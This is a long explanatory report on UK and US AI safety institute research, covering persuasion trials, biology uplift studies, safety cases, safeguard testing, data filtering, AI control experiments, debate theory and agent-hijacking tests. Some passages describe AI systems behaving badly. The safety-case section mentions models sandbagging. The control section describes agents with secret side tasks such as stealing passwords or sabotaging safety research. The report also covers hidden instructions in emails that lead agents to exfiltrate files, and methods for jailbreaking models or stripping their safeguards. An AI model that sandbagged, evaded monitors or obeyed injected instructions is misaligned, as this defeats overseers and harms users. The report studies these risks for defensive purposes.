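The AI models shifted opinion by 13 to 14 points, depending on which experiments are counted. The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Even so, no human persuader had an estimated effect above 9.9 points. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

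The researchers then slowed the AI down. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

This is stronger evidence for the importance of information than the 2025 study provided, because the researchers directly restricted how much the AI could write. The number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. But the restriction changed the length and speed of the replies, and participants felt less understood by the slower AI. The experiment therefore can't show that the number of claims explains the whole difference.

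The platform also slowed the human persuaders by not letting them copy and paste, or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept them from using AI-written text, but a real campaigner could send prepared answers. AI's lead might therefore be smaller in a real campaign. It might also be smaller against a friend or a doctor, since all the persuaders here were strangers.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If people can't tell which claims are false, a campaign has little reason to give up a persuasive model for an accurate one.

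The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but giving away part of a bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

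The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a similar follow-up on donations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A single conversation months before an election would probably matter little, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

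Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code but only 24 example conversations. UK AISI does not allow its researchers to share the rest, because the conversations often contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Outsiders can therefore repeat the statistical analysis but can't verify most of the fact-checking against the original conversations.

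### Voters looking for information

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that has not been instructed to persuade them. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied this more common use. UK AISI led the study with co-authors from the government's AI Policy Directorate, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic.

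In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The researchers then ran two randomised trials in which people looked into political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. The two methods were almost equally effective at increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones.

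This result is compatible with the persuasion studies, because a model that informs people when they ask it questions can also mislead them when a campaign instructs it to win an argument. The trials compared chatbots with internet search and found them about as good, which doesn't show that the chatbots' answers were free of errors. UK AISI acknowledges that other studies have found that AI can increase belief in misinformation.

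### Emotional reliance and flattery

Chatbots may also influence people by seeming human or being agreeable. In September 2024, UK AISI published research on whether people want AI to be more human-like. It has since studied how much people rely on AI emotionally.

The institute surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only about 5% used products designed for companionship. Rules that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

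The institute also analysed an online forum about Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour, but the rate rose about thirtyfold during one outage of the service. Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, low mood or poor sleep.

The forum posts suggest that some users are dependent on the service, but they don't show how many, because people who are upset are more likely to post. The survey can't show whether AI makes people lonelier or lonely people turn to AI. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot for several weeks. UK AISI says it has run large randomised trials on emotional effects, but its Trends Report gives results only from the survey and the forum.

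A related worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. In *Ask Don't Tell* (April 2026), UK AISI reported that users' phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is. As the title suggests, a neutral question may get a more honest answer than a stated opinion. This finding is about models' behaviour, and it would take a trial with people to show whether flattery leads them to make worse decisions.

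### Productivity at work

The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* (February 2026) describes a pilot study, carried out with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models increase workers' productivity in common tasks. The institute aimed to recruit a representative sample of the British workforce, which matters because a large gain among programmers, for example, would be little evidence of a similar gain among care workers or shop managers.

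Even a precise result would apply only to the tasks in the study. A worker who writes a report in half the time may spend the time saved checking it, or waiting for a colleague to approve it. Ministers who want to predict the effect on wages or jobs would also need to know how employers respond.

### Novices in the laboratory

The most serious question for human studies is whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. The improvement in someone's performance that comes from having access to AI is called uplift. Models already outscore experts on written biology questions, but practical work also takes manual skill and judgement that are hard to learn from text.

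UK AISI has reported two findings about novices. The first comes from a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure, using either frontier models or the internet alone. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would have been about 54%.

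The second finding concerns wet lab work, in which people handle chemicals or living material. The institute says that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The Trends Report does not give the number of participants, their success rate or the results of any control group.

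*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies; Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

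The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

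The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The confidence interval for the ratio of the actual success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

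Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, which required participants to keep cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across the tasks. After the trial, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

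UK AISI and Hong and colleagues could both be right, because they studied different questions. A model can help someone write a good plan without giving them the skill to carry it out. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle the equipment. Some novices can also succeed with AI even if it gives them no uplift. More than half of Hong's participants completed the cell culture task without AI, so a success with AI is weak evidence of uplift unless a control group attempted the same task.

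The tasks, models and training may also have differed. Hong's participants had four hours of general instruction in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for advice. More experienced users might have done better. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) instead had experts help volunteers who got stuck. This shows how people manage the later steps, but is a less realistic test of what someone could do alone.

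The studies' findings on heavy use of AI conflict more directly. UK AISI found that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no clear link in the cell culture task. Neither result shows whether heavier use affects success, because participants chose how much to use the AI. A determined person might ask more questions and also spend more time on the lab work.

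A larger trial could settle much of this. It would randomly assign novices to AI or the internet alone, train the AI group thoroughly, and measure both the plans people write and the work they complete. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Easier tasks would require fewer participants but provide less evidence about a complete project.

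The trial would also have to use current models. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. UK AISI could contribute by publishing the success rates and control groups from its internal studies without revealing the laboratory methods.

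## Research on safeguards, safety cases and alignment

DSIT accepted in the British institute's founding paper that evaluations alone were "not sufficient" to make AI safe. A test can show that a model is good at hacking, but it cannot stop criminals from using the model.

UK AISI put more of its work into solutions in 2025. In March, according to its list of posts, it set out its plan to address the gap between what AI systems can do and the measures that make them safe. Its May research agenda has a separate branch for solutions, with three teams. The Safeguard Analysis team studies measures that stop people from misusing a model. The Control team studies ways to limit the damage a model could do if it pursued harmful aims of its own. The Alignment team looks for ways to build models that do not try to cause harm. Safety cases connect the three teams' work, because writing out the full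 argument that a system is safe shows which evidence is missing.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from industries older than AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which reconsiders their use for AI, traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In such industries, engineers start the safety case early in a system's development and maintain it until they retire the system.

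In August 2024 UK AISI announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, concentrating on loss of control. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), published that November by researchers at UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, dealt with a more immediate risk, cyber-attacks. It showed how a developer could argue that a model is safe to release because it is incapable of serious harm, even without safeguards. The researchers chose this "inability argument" because it is the simplest kind. A developer could also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

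The template starts with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then replaces it with narrower claims until they are specific enough to test. The first step separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer handles them by monitoring the model after release and having a plan to take it offline.

For familiar attacks, the developer describes scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, the model helps a person without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

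Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe but require similar skills. Here the proxies are capture-the-flag challenges. The model passes this part of the safety case if it cannot raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a cyber-security apprentice.

Goemans and colleagues also included "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

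| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the main familiar attacks | Expert advice and outside review | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The proxy tasks represent real attacks | Experiments and expert judgement | The developer chose tasks that its model does badly on |
| The testers brought out the model's best performance | Records of the prompts, tools and further training they used | Attackers have better data or techniques |
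| The developer would deal with new kinds of attack in time | Monitoring and an emergency plan | Harm spreads too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable model |

### What twenty failures can prove

Suppose a model attempts a proxy task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

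(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The model could therefore succeed up to about 14% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and almost 3,000 for 0.1%.

The upper limit is higher if the attempts are not independent. If the 20 attempts were ten runs on each of two tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, they would provide about as much information as four independent attempts. The limit would then be more than 50%.

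Even thousands of failures would show only that the model fails these tasks under these conditions. The inability argument also requires that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers used prompts and tools at least as good as an attacker's, and that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Goemans and colleagues suggested training the model further on examples of success, because this would make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability, but they accepted that this could fail. The released model must also be the one that was tested and remain unchanged, which is difficult to ensure for an open-weight model because anyone can modify it and it cannot be recalled.

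The template treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues listed as a weakness. If a safety case depended on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. Goemans and colleagues thought the hardest problem was completeness, since a developer can never be sure of having thought of every scenario. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar inability argument, does not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-future AI systems.

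In cyber-security, the inability argument no longer works for the strongest models. The template's threshold was the skill of an apprentice, which Claude Mythos Preview had far exceeded by April 2026. The developer of such a model has to show instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not misbehave.

### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

In February 2025, UK AISI proposed core principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. According to its research agenda, principles like these are meant to give developers' safety teams a common way to measure how well their safeguards work.

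A safeguard test differs from a capability test because determined experts nearly always get past the safeguards eventually. How much skill, time and money they needed is therefore more useful to know than whether they succeeded. The agenda also calls for testers to measure the inconvenience to ordinary users, since a filter that blocked every question about biology would be hard to get round but would make the model useless to biologists.

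In May 2025 the institute published an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. An argument of this kind accepts that the model could help an attacker, so it has to connect the difficulty of breaking the safeguards to the amount of harm that remains. The basic calculation is simple:

expected harmful incidents = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share who then succeed with the model's help

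As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year would try to misuse a model, and 10% of those with full access would succeed. Without safeguards, there would be 20 incidents a year. If only 5% of the 200, or 10 people, could get past the safeguards, there would be one incident a year.

Expert tests help estimate the share who would get through, but that share could rise towards 100% overnight if someone published a working method, and the expected number of incidents would return to 20 a year. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs a weakness. The 2025 agenda lists rapid repair and monitoring among the protections that need better tests.

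The institute's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express. They had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they had tested, and they reported such problems to the companies to fix.

Six hours of specialist work would deter a casual user but not a criminal group with a budget. The figure also comes from one model and one kind of misuse, so another system might resist for much longer or hardly at all. Automation could make expert time a poor measure of security. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems, and people with little expertise might be able to use such a tool.

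Safeguards built for chatbots may also work badly for agents. UK AISI's AgentHarm, a set of tests from 2025, measures whether agents refuse harmful tasks that take several steps. Leading models complied surprisingly often, even when testers did not try to bypass the safeguards. When testers did bypass them, the agents could still carry out the steps competently, which makes such an attack much more useful to a criminal than one that leaves the model confused.

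### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Users can disable most safeguards once a developer publishes a model's weights, by switching off filters and training the model to stop refusing. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it easy and cheap to remove the safeguards from highly capable open-weight models.

Developers can try to solve this problem earlier by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and users have no hidden ability to unlock. For this to work, the filter has to remove enough to weaken the dangerous ability without weakening useful ones, and relearning the missing material has to be difficult.

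Studies suggest that filtering a language model's training data can selectively reduce its harmful knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. The models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, while the models kept their useful abilities. For example, on a test where guessing would score 25%, a model that used to score 55% would score 45%.

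In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens from the training data weakened the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models.

It is less clear how long the protection lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological text. The University of Oxford (2025) described this as more than ten times as effective as the best earlier methods. However, a team that included UK AISI staff later estimated that an attacker with suitable data could undo the same protection for less than $100.

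There was also reason to doubt that data filtering would be durable in specialised biological models. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) described tests of Evo 2, an open-weight model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its genetic training data. A small amount of further training restored much of the missing ability, and the filtering seemed not to have removed all of the knowledge in the first place.

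In October 2026, the team with UK AISI staff published a more controlled study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from words. The team trained its own models from scratch, both with and without viral proteins in the data, whereas earlier work on Evo 2 had no unfiltered version to compare with. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

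In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the mutations in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance. For the largest model, filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models gained only 36% as much (confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

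The average hides large differences between viruses. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the largest model's mutation predictions worse. A developer who relied on the average might believe that a model performed poorly on viruses it could still handle well.

Further training on the filtered-out data restored almost all the lost performance. In the most expensive case, the computing time cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, but even ten times the highest figure would be less than $800. An attacker would still need the data and some skill in machine learning, so filtering may deter a novice but would hardly slow down a competent laboratory.

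Developers could instead keep the weights private and give access only to approved users. A second UK AISI study, published the same day, tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool will protect less than its developer expects. Guerra doubts that anyone will ever make a fully tamper-resistant model. She recommends several layers of defence, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, because instructions from a model are only a small part of what an attacker would need.

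### Controlling a model that might have bad aims

In its control research, the institute assumes that a model may be working against its users. Developers can still use such a model if other systems monitor it and limit its access. The Control team mostly studies AI agents inside AI companies, where the agents may have access to sensitive code and computers.

UK AISI has sketched a safety case to show that an agent of this kind will not leak confidential information. A red team, acting as the attacker, makes a model try as hard as it can to get data past the company's defences. If the red team is weaker than the model it imitates, the defences will look better than they are, so the argument holds only if the red team has brought out the model's full ability. The defences must also work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer must estimate the remaining risk cautiously.

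The institute tests these defences in replicas of the systems developers use. An agent gets a legitimate programming job and a secret second task, such as stealing a password or sabotaging safety research, and the testers record how often the monitor notices. In July 2026 UK AISI also reported early lessons from testing the monitors AI companies use internally. The institute does not expect present control methods to work on systems far better at getting round them, so it also researches alignment.

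### Guarantees about a trained system

The Alignment team concentrates on honesty because a dishonest system could hide evidence that it was dangerous, and researchers could use an honest one to help with other alignment problems. Honesty is hard to train because people must recognise good answers to reward them, and future systems may give answers that nobody can check.

The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that some claim about an AI system will be true if a process, such as its training, has converged. Training has converged when the system has settled on a strategy it can no longer improve. For example, a guarantee might state that a system will answer correctly once it has learned to earn the highest possible reward.

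The proof assumes that training converges, so researchers also need evidence that real training does. It may not, because a model that never gives an honest answer during training never receives the higher reward that honesty would have earned. UK AISI therefore planned theoretical work on how to make models explore enough during training, and experiments to test whether the assumptions hold for real models.

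### How debate is meant to reward honesty

The institute's main candidate for such a guarantee is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge and the winner gets the reward. Geoffrey Irving, later the institute's chief scientist, proposed the method with two colleagues in 2018.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large software change. One system writes the code and the other looks for a mistake. The critic says that a function gives the wrong result, and its author defends it line by line. The critic then disputes a single line, which depends on an existing code library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can check in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

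A false answer must depend on a false claim. If the critic can always point to the part of the argument that contains it, the debate will eventually reach an error that a person can see. A true answer has no such error, so its defender can win every exchange. If each round halves the disputed part, an argument with a million steps needs only about 20 rounds.

The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power could settle much harder problems by judging a debate than by working alone. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false claim.

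### The problem of obfuscated arguments

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. But finding those numbers can take so long that common forms of encryption depend on nobody being able to do it.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by claiming that such a number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it guesses, it will probably pick a range with no divisor, and the judge will see that the dishonest debater's claim about that range is true. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Obfuscation also appeared without prompting in debate experiments in 2020.

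In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed a way around the problem that required debaters to write out their whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. This protects the honest debater but gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that most of the argument can stay unwritten.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 method changes the second debater's job. The first debater, called the prover, still gives an answer and divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim, and human judgement settles the last round. The prover is rewarded for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward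 is greater when the error is larger.

If a dishonest prover makes five claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each claim an 80% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only 20 percentage points. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 4 points, so the prover gains little from a mistake that it can't find either.

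The main theorem has two parts. In the formulas, *d* is the number of levels in the argument, *ρ* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, and *η* is a small margin:

- An honest prover with a suitable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
- A good enough estimator can hold any prover to an average reward of (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

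The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover, and it can reduce *η* by using more. Together, the two results imply that a prover with a high enough reward gives mostly correct answers. If a trained prover earns 95% of 1/ρ^(d+1) against such an estimator, and *η* is 1% of that amount, at least 94% of the prover's answers must be correct. This guarantee is asymptotic because it depends on training having produced an estimator that good.

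### What the proof assumes

The guarantee for honest provers depends on two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up, and its argument must be stable. Stable means that if each smaller answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the errors have at most a probability ρ·ε of changing the conclusion.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with 20 steps that must all be correct is much more fragile. A 5% chance of error in each step could mean that one of the 20 is always wrong, so *ρ* is 20. Many mathematical proofs have this form, while conclusions from a large body of scientific evidence tend to be more stable.

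Without stability, the estimator can still defeat a false argument, so the method is no less safe. It is less useful, though, because the estimator will also defeat some true arguments.

The theorem would be hard to apply in practice. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the reward that separates honest from dishonest provers is 1/4,096, whereas the reward in a single final round can be as large as 1, so it could take a huge number of debates to distinguish such a small average from chance. The limit on the estimator's computing power also grows about eightfold with every additional claim in a round, so each round can contain only a few claims. The proof shows that obfuscation can be overcome in principle, but a company couldn't use it as a training method.

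The theorem also needed a correction, because an early version defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found the error and repaired the proof. The corrected version is dated July 2026. Errors in unpublished proofs are common, but a developer's safety case that relied on the first version would have been flawed.

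The theorem leaves other problems unsolved. Human judges may make the same mistake repeatedly, and a debater could learn to exploit it. An honest system can also be wrong. And because the guarantee concerns averages, it can't rule out one disastrous lie among thousands of honest answers.

### Experiments on debate

Several groups tested simpler forms of debate in 2023 and 2024, mostly with AI models as both debaters and judge. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, these experiments gave some signs that debate leads to more accurate judgements on standard question sets. The experiments did not test whether training with prover-estimator debate makes a model honest.

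According to UK AISI's 2025 agenda, experiments still had to establish whether debate measurably improves performance, whether training reliably reaches the stable point that the proofs assume, whether unstable arguments are a problem in practice, and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted. The corrected paper of July 2026 still cites no debate experiment later than 2024. Theoretical work has progressed faster than testing. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), for example, cites the institute's debate research alongside methods from cryptography for checking long computations.

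In 2025, Irving and three colleagues published a sketch of an alignment safety case based on debate. The case for debate remains incomplete by the institute's own standard, because its agenda says that researchers need empirical results before they can rely on such arguments.

### A theoretical programme in an empirical institute

The debate research doesn't fit the 2024 description of the institutes' work as mainly empirical. Its methods come from game theory and the mathematics of computation, and its main result is a theorem about systems that do not yet exist, whereas empirical work tests current models, for example on whether they can hack a network. In the foreword to the founding paper, Donelan had promised to move discussion of AI away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the empirical.

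The other half of the description, "problem-oriented", fits much better. The Alignment team chooses its theoretical questions by writing a safety case and looking for the weakest step. It made obfuscated arguments a priority because they would defeat a particular training method. Similarly, the safeguards team studies data filtering because open-weight models lack other protection.

Theory is also a small part of what the institute publishes. Almost all of its listed posts are about tests, experiments, tools and partnerships, and its work on safeguards and control is empirical too. The 2024 description is therefore still accurate for most of the institute's research, though it barely reflects how abstract the rest has become.

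It is uncertain how much of the theoretical work will stay inside government. Irving finished his part of the debate paper at UK AISI but has since moved to an organisation called Resolution, and two of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the American centre from 2024 to 2026, now leads theoretical alignment research at the Alignment Research Center, a separate organisation, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026). UK AISI also funds alignment research elsewhere, so the programme could continue even if fewer of its researchers were civil servants.

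## The American institute's measurement work inside a standards agency

The American institute does much less theoretical work than UK AISI and concentrates on measurement, the speciality of its parent agency, NIST. NIST keeps official time, maintains weights and measures, and calibrates instruments. It also sells standard reference materials, which are samples whose properties it has measured very precisely. A laboratory that tests water for lead can use such a sample to check whether its equipment gives the right answer.

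NIST also writes voluntary technical guidelines. Companies have more reason to follow them when customers ask for them or standards organisations adopt them. In a pilot project called "zero drafts", NIST writes the first version of an AI standard, collects comments and gives the text to standards organisations. The first two drafts cover how to test AI systems and how to document models and datasets.

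US AISI's May 2024 strategy suited a standards agency because none of its three goals (better safety science, wider use of good practice, and support for others in the field) required the power to give orders. The agency followed its usual process for the guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, by publishing a draft, inviting comments and publishing a revised draft.

### Agent hijacking

In January 2025 US AISI published its first experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a calendar invitation. For example, an agent asked to summarise the day's messages might send the user's files to a stranger because one message contained an instruction to do so. Testers plant such attacks in a simulated workspace and count how often the agent follows the hidden instructions. The institute also released its improved test software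 for others to use.

The work continued after the institute became CAISI. Staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. In a March update on its AI work, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A model trained to withstand a well-known attack may still be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

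CAISI built an automated system that tries versions of an attack, keeps the most successful and modifies them further. The number of attempts the system needs is a measure of how hard the model is to hijack. UK AISI similarly measures safeguards by the effort it takes to defeat them. The tailored attacks worked against leading models, and CAISI found Chinese models much more vulnerable than American ones.

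### What changed under CAISI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen tasks. According to a recruitment notice from CAISI that December, they cover security research, national security evaluations, global competition in AI, measurement science, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards. (Canada has a separate CAISI, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which has kept "safety" in its name.)

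Much of the earlier security work survived. Companies still volunteer their models for tests before release, and in May 2026 CAISI extended these arrangements to Google, Microsoft and xAI, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports. US AISI had also set up the TRAINS taskforce, in which defence, energy, intelligence and health agencies test models for national security risks. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. When the centre was renamed, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" (quoted in MacKenzie, writing for the group).

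The new work is more commercial and more concerned with China. CAISI's focus areas in March 2026 included spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The Action Plan called for evaluating whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI also planned guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

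NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that it became the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. One of its six task groups still covers chemical and biological security. The consortium's achievements before the renaming are hard to judge because NIST had not published records of its meetings or results, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

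The initiatives CAISI advertised in December 2025 included tests of hacking and biological capabilities, studies of AI's effect on productivity, and checks on automatic graders. They did not include alignment research or tests for loss of control. The 2024 description of the institutes' research as empirical and problem-oriented therefore fits CAISI better than it fits UK AISI, although the problems CAISI works on now include economic rivalry as well as safety.

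### Placing every model on one scale

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models, covering several from DeepSeek. One conclusion, according to NIST's summary, was that "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". Later reports focus on how far Chinese models trail American ones, which requires measuring both on a common scale.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Marks from two different exams are hard to compare, because one exam may have been easier. But if enough students have answered questions from both, a statistician can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is:

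p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. CAISI reports capability in points, and 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds:

odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^((A's points − B's points)/400)

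In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It then plotted the best American and Chinese models' scores against their release dates and drew a trend line for each country. The lag is the time between American models reaching a given level and Chinese models reaching it.

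A single score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one mathematics test but lost by 32% to 46% on hacking challenges. The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI gave DeepSeek's model only some of the challenges and used item response theory to predict its score on the full set.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

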